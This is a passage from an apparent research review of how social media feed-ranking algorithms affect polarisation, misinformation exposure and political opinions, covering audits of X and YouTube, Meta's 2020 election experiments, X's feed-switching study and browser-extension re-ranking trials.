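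Epstein and colleagues measured how well posts matched users' values. They did not measure anger, although press coverage such as 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) presented the finding that way. A post that praises tradition can clash with a reader's values without angering anyone. Their proposed explanation does involve confrontation, however. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but the 2023 version of X's formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may therefore get more posts of the same kind, argue with those too, and so on.

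The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had 961 engagement events with value labels, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the finding rests on about 65 replies. A general tilt towards conservative posts would also make the feed fit Democrats less well, even if nobody replied in anger. According to Nature Asia, the 2026 *Nature* experiment found that X's feed algorithm showed more conservative posts. Epstein told 404 Media that he could not yet say which explanation was right.

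Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported the reply explanation in his response to the study, writing that the prediction of replies had been the largest source of "ragebait". He said that X had since multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Outsiders can't check that figure, but if it is roughly right, a platform can remove much of the effect by adjusting one term of its formula, without a recommender that models its users' opinions.

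### YouTube and the user's own demand

A different worry about YouTube is that a viewer who simply accepts the next suggestion will drift towards extremism. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* traces the idea to a newspaper article in which Zeynep Tufekci called the site "the great radicalizer", and to an early audit that found routes from milder channels to the far right. An automated account, or sock puppet, can test this directly because it has no tastes of its own, so whatever it receives beyond its training comes from the recommender.

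Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran 100,000 such accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Each account watched 100 videos of one political leaning, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded each account's homepage and had it follow the "up next" suggestions for 20 videos. They scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), based on which politicians and other public figures were followed by the people who tweeted each video.

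The homepage reflected the training. The first suggestion was very left for 58% of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. But 16% of the very-left accounts got a first suggestion from the right, and 8% of the very-right accounts got one from the left. Following the suggestions made little difference to how extreme the videos were. The average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very-right ones, and it did not become detectably more extreme for the others.

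Channels already listed as problematic made up a growing share of the suggestions along the trail, but never more than 2.5%. Over 32% of accounts encountered at least one such channel, rising to 40% of the very-right accounts. The lists include QAnon and white-identity channels, but also categories called "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", so the 2.5% covers more than extremism. Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* cites a study that put recommendations of videos from extremist channels at 0.4%.

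A sock puppet's feed still doesn't reveal what a real viewer would have watched anyway. To separate the two, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. From a panel of 87,988 Americans they selected 32 people with centrist histories and 93 with far-right ones, deliberately oversampling a group that accounted for only 1.12% of histories. For each person, four accounts watched the same 60 videos. One then continued with the next 60 videos the person had actually watched. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions instead, taking the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The researchers calculated

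preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the suggested videos

Under all three rules, the real people watched more partisan videos on average than the accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but persisted longer on the homepage.

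This is good evidence that YouTube does not lead passive viewers to extreme videos, at least since it changed its recommender in 2019. It is weaker evidence against slow shifts in preference, because the people in the panel had already been choosing from YouTube's suggestions, and the calculation counts any effect of those suggestions on their tastes as their own preference. Other studies of real viewing histories, which Hosseinmardi and colleagues review, make a large slow shift less likely. In those studies, consumption of radical videos did not rise on average over many months, and it closely tracked what the same people read elsewhere on the web.

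Audits agree less about which way YouTube leans. Among the centrist accounts that Haroon and colleagues trained, 44% got a first suggestion from the right or far right. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, based on 360 automated accounts, reached the opposite conclusion. Such results can depend on how researchers label videos and what the accounts did beforehand. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking*, point out that earlier audits trained their accounts only inside YouTube, although Google also tracks people's reading on news sites and can use it to choose videos. Older audits have also become harder to repeat because YouTube has closed the data access that many of them needed, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025).

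### How much misinformation people see

Large totals can make misinformation seem more common than it is. In 2017 Facebook reported that posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation, had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. Those posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds, or one item in 25,000, according to *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online*, the Computational Social Science Lab's summary of a 2024 *Nature* article by Ceren Budak and colleagues.

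An average share can mislead in the other direction. A figure of 0.5% could mean that every user meets one such item in 200, or that such items make up half of what 1% of users see and the other users see none. The truth seems closer to the second case. Nir Grinberg and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that 1% of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80% of exposure to fake-news sources during the 2016 election. The few people who see a lot of false content do so mainly because they look for it, according to Fair Observer's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Social Media Misinformation* (2024), another account of the research by Budak and colleagues.

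More recent numbers are also low. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* covers about 16.6 million tweets from September 2021 that contained links, of which 0.47% linked to sites that the rating company NewsGuard scored as unreliable. The share among tweets people saw could have been higher or lower than this share of tweets posted, depending on how Twitter ranked them.

Because exposure to unreliable sources is concentrated in a small group of users, capping those sources at 2% of the items in each feed would change little for most people but a great deal for that group. The platform would lose the most engagement from these users because they want the content, and they could still go directly to the sites.

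### Effects on what people post

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking affects the people who write posts as well as those who read them. The effect on writers is slower, and counting what each user sees leaves it out. Writers notice which messages reach the most people and produce more of them, which over time changes the supply for everybody. For example, if a candidate's staff see that attacks reach three times as many people as policy posts, they will write more attacks, and readers with a chronological feed will get those too.

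If Clementson is right, ranking can do serious damage even when experiments find that a ranked feed barely persuades anyone. Such experiments change the feeds of some users for a few months, while everyone else keeps writing for the old ranking. Stray and colleagues similarly expect a less divisive ranking to do more good across a whole platform than in their experiment, partly because it would change creators' incentives. Clementson's article is a commentary and contains no new test of the idea, but there is some evidence that writers do adapt to ranking.

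The best-known case is Facebook, which in January 2018 announced a ranking that favoured "meaningful social interactions" by giving more weight to comments, reshares and emoji reactions. The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* reports that the company's own researchers found its ranking favoured posts that drew emoji reactions, particularly the angry face, and that posts with many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, political parties in Europe had told Facebook's staff that the 2018 change pushed them towards posting attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and attributed this to the new ranking.

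This testimony is unusually direct because the people who changed their posts gave the reason themselves. But it is one team's estimate, and a party has an interest in blaming Facebook for its own negative campaigning.

US politicians, too, learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms*. It is harder to tell how much of that attention was due to ranking, because followers who share and applaud an insult reward its author under any feed, including a chronological one. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, suggests that this feedback from audiences to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. If he is right, a platform that changed its ranking formula but still displayed like and share counts would remove only part of the incentive.

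### The choice of baseline

If writers adapt to ranking, the chronological feed is a poor picture of a world without it. Amplification is a ratio:

amplification = share of a kind of post in the ranked feed ÷ its share in the baseline

Suppose that hostile posts make up 30% of a ranked feed and 20% of the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. The ranking amplifies them by a factor of 1.5. But if years of ranking have made those accounts more hostile, and only 10% of their newest posts would otherwise have been hostile, the full effect is a factor of 3. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem and a related one, that the ranked timeline also influences which accounts people follow. A chronological feed has its own bias, towards the accounts that post most often.

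On some platforms, people see so few posts from accounts they follow that those posts can hardly serve as a baseline. *The Missing Link* reports that only 7% of what people see on Instagram and 17% of what they see on Facebook comes from friends or accounts they follow. Researchers then need another comparison. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes models that predict how partisan a feed would be if recommendations depended only on measures such as a video's plays, likes, comments and shares. This can help separate a political lean from a preference for popular videos, but earlier recommendations helped make those videos popular.

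Linking a feed's content to changes in its readers is harder still. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the Covid-19 pandemic, and combined repeated surveys with records of their browsing. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Stray and colleagues cite a study that surveyed Twitter users repeatedly during their daily lives and found that affective polarisation rose in the short term when they used the site. Neither study isolates the effect of ranking. For example, people may open Twitter because a politician has just done something outrageous, which would have made them angrier with the other party that day whatever the feed showed them.

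## Experiments on engagement ranking, in the laboratory and on platforms

A randomised experiment can isolate the effect of ranking because it assigns people to feeds at random. In the large experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, a different ranking changed what people saw and how much they used the platform, but did not measurably change affective polarisation. On X, switching the ranking on did shift some political opinions.

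### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with outside academics to test several changes to live feeds around the 2020 US election. Participants were adults who accepted an invitation at the top of their feed. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the invitation reached 14.6 million Facebook users and that 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to take part. The altered feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December, and participants answered up to five surveys between the end of August and Christmas. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

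In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, Iyer reports, they saw almost half as much uncivil content. However, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Facebook's ranking had therefore shown users more uncivil content, much as Twitter's showed them more hostile tweets, but a smaller share of posts from untrustworthy sources. The change of feed made no significant difference to issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge.

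Another group of Facebook users got a feed without reshared posts. Political news in their feeds fell by more than half, but content from untrustworthy sources fell by only 30.6%, according to the science news service Scimex. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that participants also knew less about the news and were no less polarised.

In a third experiment, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything 23,377 users would see from friends, Pages and groups that shared their political leaning. They made the demotion as strong as they could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty. The average participant went from 143 like-minded posts a day to 92. Sources with no clear leaning filled most of the gap, and participants engaged with the remaining like-minded posts at a higher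 rate than before. The demotion had no significant effect on any of the eight main measures of political attitudes, or in any of 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with more extreme views.

The three changes had quite different effects on what people saw on Facebook:

| Feed | Like-minded sources | Sources from the other side | Content from untrustworthy sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | – |
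| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | up by more than two-thirds |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | down 30.6% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% | down 28% |

The last column is only roughly comparable across rows. Untrustworthy sources supplied 2.6% of the normal feed by the reshare experiment's measure, but 0.76% by Nyhan and colleagues' measure.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026), from the same project, tested the removal of posts by sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. This is close to the cap on low-rated sources described earlier. Exposure to such content fell by about 70% on both platforms, but beliefs and attitudes did not measurably change, even among people who had previously seen a lot of it.

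Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, gives several reasons for caution in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The cap removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice, so the cap did nothing about sources they had missed. That gap may be large, since one estimate put the total impact of unflagged misleading posts about Covid vaccines at 46 times that of everything the fact-checkers caught.

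Untrustworthy sources supplied a much larger share of what the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook accounts saw, about 60% of their political and social content from Pages and groups. If a cap could change beliefs within three months, the change should have been most likely in this group. The estimates for these accounts are less precise, but they show no sign of a change.

### The emergency measures

After the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to slow the spread of claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which affected the control group's feed. Readers could therefore conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation, when some of the protection came from the temporary changes.

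Bagchi and colleagues found, in a separate Meta dataset of links, that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the share under ordinary ranking would still have been about 22% lower than in the chronological feed (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). The measures began about six weeks into the thirteen-week experiment, which makes the correction smaller, but a surge of election falsehoods may have masked part of their effect. The two datasets also define untrustworthy content differently, so this is a rough check, but it suggests that the emergency measures explain only part of the difference.

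Guess and colleagues had already cautioned in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, part of an exchange with Sandra González-Bailón, one of the project's academics, and her co-authors, objects that when academics rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories, others can't replicate their findings. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that the researchers had to register their plans in advance, but Meta was free to change the ranking during the experiment. The public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes.

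The criticism weakens the finding about exposure more than the findings about attitudes. But it means that no participant had Facebook's usual ranking for the whole three months, so the null results apply to a feed with less misinformation than usual.

### What the null results rule out

"No significant effect" can mean that an effect is close to zero or that the experiment was too small to detect it. In a blog post about the three original experiments, Cunningham (2023) worked out how large an effect they could have missed. The 95% confidence intervals for affective polarisation were about ±0.03 SD. In the historical figures he cites, 1 SD is about 23 degrees on the feeling thermometer, so 0.03 SD is about 0.7 degrees, roughly as much as the gap between the parties has widened in an average year.

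Participants had used the altered feed for about a month and a half, on average, when they answered the questions. Affective polarisation in the US rose by about 1.1 SD over 40 years. A cause that produced that whole rise at a steady rate would add only about 0.003 SD in a month and a half, around a tenth of the smallest effect the experiments could detect.

Cunningham also notes that the changes reached only the participants, not their friends and family, and cut the political content they saw on Facebook by about 15%. He guesses that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure. If he is right, the results are compatible with social media having caused the entire rise.

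He doubts that it did, but for other reasons. Affective polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to be online, and it has not risen consistently in other countries where people use social media just as much. The experiments rule out large, quick effects of these changes to the feed, but the case against a large, slow effect depends on the historical evidence.

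### Switching X's ranking on and off

Every participant in the Meta experiments started with a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching between ranked and chronological feeds in both directions, without X's cooperation. This was possible because X lets users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. In July 2023 they asked active US users which one they had been using. About 76% said the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% said the chronological one. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stick to it for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people.

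| Outcome | Effect of switching the ranking on (percentage points) | Effect of switching it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Puts Republican priorities first | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

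All the effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. On an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved people 0.02 SD in the same direction. More than 3,700 people had started on the ranked feed, so the estimate for switching it off is precise enough to rule out a full reversal.

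Neither switch affected a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation. People changed their views on Trump's legal troubles or the war in Ukraine without changing how they felt about either party. Ideological polarisation on these issues may still have increased, because the shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved. But the sample was too small to test differences between groups reliably.

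#### The accounts people follow

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts people followed while the ranking was on. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both versions of some participants' feeds. Compared with the chronological version, the ranked one had about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal ones and 27% more from political activists, but 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Someone who later switches back still follows those accounts, and so sees their posts.

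The extension data support this explanation. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the ranking on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed with the chronological feed throughout. Seven weeks of ranking had changed the chronological baseline, a problem that Milli and colleagues had acknowledged in their own comparison.

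The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. Only about 280 people in each group had started on the chronological feed and shared the list of accounts they followed, so a difference of 3.7 percentage points is about ten people. People who choose the chronological feed may also respond to ranking differently from those who keep the default. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to match the two groups on age, education and other characteristics, and the results held, but they acknowledge they can't rule out differences in personality. Because users have to opt out of the ranking, many participants had probably seen it before the experiment.

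If the effect comes from the accounts people follow, leaving a platform should have effects that switching off the ranking does not, because leaving also removes those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments that paid people to deactivate their accounts. In 2018, a month without Facebook lowered an index of political polarisation by 0.16 SD. The second experiment, which Iyer describes, enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Self-reported net votes for Trump fell, but by too little to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

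Cunningham shows that much of the 2018 result came from one question, about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect is half the size and no longer significant. The two questions about warmth towards the parties showed no significant effect. The deactivation experiments therefore fit the explanation but support it only weakly.

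### Rankings that reward engagement, in the laboratory

For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site where they could watch one person's behaviour change what the next person saw. Researchers can rarely do this on a real platform. Each participant saw a ranked list of articles, clicked on one and could then "highlight" it, which was similar to liking or sharing it. Each article and participant had a position on a five-point scale from extreme left to extreme right.

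Two settings control the ranking. A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, while a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η, so η is the reward for active engagement. The other, λ, controls personalisation. Readers on the left, in the centre and on the right have separate rankings, and a click in one group counts 1 − λ times as much in the other groups' rankings. Everyone sees the same list when λ = 0, and each group's list depends entirely on its own members when λ = 1.

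As an invented example, suppose 80 moderate left-wing readers click on a moderate article and 2% of them highlight it, while 20 readers on the extreme left click on a more extreme article and 20% highlight it. With η = 0, highlights don't count, and the moderate article leads by 80 points to 20. With η = 100, the highest value in the simulations, the moderate article scores 80 + 1.6 × 100 = 240 and the extreme article scores 20 + 4 × 100 = 420. Highlights from four readers are then enough to rank the extreme article first for everybody on the left.

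Its position then affects what moderates read. In the model, the probability that a reader clicks on the article at rank r is proportional to

β^(N − r) × C

where N is the number of articles in the list and C is the chance that a reader with those politics chooses an article with that slant. The number β, which is at least 1, measures the pull of a higher position. Moving up one place makes an article β times as likely to get the click, relative to the others, whatever its slant.

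A first experiment supported the assumptions. Participants favoured articles near the top of the list and articles that matched their politics, and those with more extreme views highlighted more. In a second experiment, D'Ignazi and colleagues compared a plain popularity ranking with one that combined strong personalisation and a strong reward for highlights. With the combined ranking, readers clicked on more extreme articles, and the articles that left-wing and right-wing readers chose were further apart.

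This is direct evidence that rewarding engagement can polarise what people read, even when the recommender does not plan ahead. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed, and in their model readers' politics stay fixed while only the list changes. The second experiment varied the engagement reward and personalisation together, so only the simulations separate their effects.

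Naijia Liu and colleagues measured opinions in four experiments, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Nearly 9,000 people used a site that imitated YouTube, with real videos and real recommendations, which the researchers had adjusted to be either politically balanced or slanted. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' policy views. Exposure was brief, however, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of months of viewing.

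### Why the results differ

The length of the experiments explains little of the difference in results between Meta's platforms and X. The Meta participants answered questions about their attitudes after about a month and a half, on average, and the X participants after seven weeks.

The amount of politics in the feed is a better candidate explanation. About half the posts in X's ranked feed were political in 2023, whereas political content made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. Facebook's ranking showed people less political content than a chronological feed would have, while X's showed them more and replaced much of the news coverage with posts by activists. Turning off Facebook's ranking and turning on X's therefore both add politics to the feed, but X's users get much more of it, and more of it from one side.

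The timing of an experiment also matters. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that opinions may be especially hard to change during a heated presidential campaign, whereas X's experiment took place more than a year before the next election. Clementson takes the two sets of results to mean that persuasion varies with platform, population and timing.

The experiments may disagree partly because they asked different questions. People probably hold firmer feelings about the parties than opinions about a recent criminal investigation, and neither Meta's experiments nor X's found an effect on feelings about the parties. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Nyhan and colleagues also asked about policy issues, candidates and the conduct of the election, and found no significant change in those answers.

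The most important difference is probably between removing a ranking from people who are used to it and introducing it to people who are not. All the Meta experiments changed the feeds of existing users, and switching the ranking off in the X experiment also had no effect on opinions. Nobody has tested introducing the ranking to people who are not used to it on Facebook. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warn that an increase might polarise people more than a decrease depolarises them. One of their findings is slight evidence against a lasting effect of early exposure. If years of ranking had fixed people's attitudes, newer Facebook users should have responded more to the change, but the effects did not vary with the number of years since a person had joined.

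If Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is right, an experiment lasting a few months could miss most of the benefit of limiting a recommender, because people would still follow the accounts they had added under the old ranking. Experiments can also miss small effects. When Stray and colleagues re-ranked feeds with a browser extension, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The chronological-feed experiment of 2020 might have missed an effect of that size because, by the figures Cunningham quotes, it could reliably detect only effects of 0.032 SD or more.

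## Experiments that re-rank the feed from outside the platform

The experiment on X could compare only the two feeds the company already offered. Researchers normally need a platform's collaboration to test a ranking that no platform offers, and they rarely get it, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Some have avoided the need for collaboration by using a browser extension, a small program that volunteers install. It changes the feed after the platform has sent it but before it appears on the screen. These trials come closest to testing how a constraint on a recommender would affect real people.

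### Ten days on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the procedure in detail.

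When a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model picked out the political ones. The model checked each of these for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The server then reordered the posts and returned the feed. The process added about three seconds when the feed first opened, including for the control groups.

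Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In the first, they moved hostile posts far down the feed, where participants could still find them by scrolling. In the second, they added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds, since they had no access to all the posts on X. They left all feeds unchanged for three days, then altered the treatment groups' feeds for a week.

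Hostile posts had made up 10.6% of what participants saw. Pushing them down the feed cut exposure by 91%, and inserting more raised it by 23%. The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly reach zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence, but two effects in the predicted directions are less likely to be due to chance. The shifts were slightly larger in surveys placed in the feed. In those surveys, participants also reported less anger and sadness when hostile posts were reduced and more when they were increased, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed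 no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The 2020 Meta studies, which found no effect on polarisation, changed the feed's order or sources regardless of the posts' tone. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts, which may be why they found an effect with far fewer people. They describe the posts they inserted as "attitudinally-aligned", meaning in line with the participant's own politics. If that description is accurate, hostile posts from people's own side made them colder towards the other side. This supports the modellers who assume that content people agree with polarises them, at least when it is hostile, rather than Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, which assumes that only opposing content does.

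The effects were similar in size although the changes in exposure were very different. Removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts produced a gain of about two degrees, while increasing them by less than a quarter produced a slightly larger loss. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the inserted posts scored higher for hostility, which may explain why the smaller change had a similar effect. The confidence intervals are too wide to be sure, but a platform shouldn't assume that halving exposure would bring half the benefit.

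### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three rankers through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. Each of 9,386 participants received either an unchanged feed or one of these:

- Uprank Bridging reordered posts and comments by six qualities of the text, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning, as measured by Perspective, a set of classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit.
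- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same six qualities but deducted points for insults, threats, moral outrage and the like.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts about politics and social issues with others that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
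- Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, matched to the topics in the user's feed, up to 15% of the posts seen in a day.

Diverse Approval is an example of bridging-based ranking, which promotes content that appeals to groups who usually disagree. X uses the same principle in Community Notes, its system for adding corrections to posts. In the Challenge, the language model estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average member of each party would find a post. The post's score was the lower of the two estimates, and only posts scoring at least 3 qualified. A post rated 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans therefore did not qualify, even though its average was above 3.

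The two Perspective rankers look for bridging qualities in the wording instead. For the version that also penalised toxicity, the formula was

score = B − ½P − ½T

where B is the average of the six good qualities, P measures manipulative or divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering and scapegoating, and T measures toxicity. This is a weighted sum, like X's own formula, but it uses properties of the text in place of predicted responses. Suppose a heartfelt rant scores 0.6 for B, 0.8 for P and 0.6 for T, while a calmer post scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Uprank Bridging puts the rant first because it considers only B. With the deductions, the rant falls to −0.1 and the calmer post, at 0.35, goes first.

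#### Effects on polarisation

With all five rankers pooled, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The thermometer gap alone narrowed by 1.48 degrees, about as much as it widens in two and a half years on the long-run trend in the United States. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, by roughly equal amounts.

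The statistical evidence is modest. The narrowing of the thermometer gap is significant only at the 10% level. The fall in the index is a little over twice its standard error (p ≈ 0.02), but Stray and colleagues had registered ten primary outcomes in advance. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% test. A strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005, which the fall in the index does not meet. However, the estimates for all five rankers are in the same direction, which supports the result.

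In the table, a dagger marks estimates that are significant at the 5% level. Time is active use in a desktop browser.

| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) | All three (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† | −0.06 |
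| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 | −0.30† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Pooled, as published | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† | −0.19 |

Only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarisation significantly on their own, but the experiment was too small to show whether they work better than the other rankers. "Diverse Approval", the purest case of bridging-based ranking, had the weakest estimated effect. The problem may be the scoring rather than the idea of bridging, because Stray and colleagues had not systematically checked how well the language model judged what each party would value.

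Most of the other preregistered outcomes showed no significant change, including well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence and beliefs about the other side's support for it. Even Add News had no significant effect on news knowledge. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

#### Effects on time and experience

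In the published pooled figures, people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, says they don't know why.

The pooled times may also be wrong. On every platform, they are within 0.001 minutes of the paper's separate estimates for the two Perspective rankers combined, and the pooled counts of likes, shares and other engagement match exactly. This would be very unlikely if the other three rankers were included. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. These have the same directions as the published figures, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

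User experience got slightly worse. The researchers asked whether people had recently learned something useful on each platform, made a meaningful connection, been affected negatively or seen content that was bad for the world. The pooled index of their answers fell by 0.038 SD, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often unpleasant and that posts contradicting people's preconceptions can be too. Both rankers also added posts from accounts the participants did not follow. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge summary, the team had barely tested the rankers on users beforehand, so some of the decline may be avoidable.

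An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, gives some support for this. Researchers tested three feeds on 2,000 people: an engagement-based feed, a feed that limited the influence of the most extreme users, and a chronological feed (MediaCat, *Study*). The feed that limited extreme users' influence showed less toxicity and moral outrage than the engagement-based one, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the 2024 election (Northwestern University, 2026).

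### Opposing news and hidden toxic posts

Add News resembles an intervention that Levy (2021) tested in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*. Levy randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to conservative or liberal news outlets, rather than changing the feed directly. People offered outlets from the other side became less negative about the opposing party, but their political opinions did not change. Stray and colleagues put the effect at 0.96 degrees, or 0.03 SD, close to their own result.

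Levy also found that Facebook's ranking was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones, even when they had subscribed to both. Offering people more sources may therefore achieve little if the recommender ranks the new ones low.

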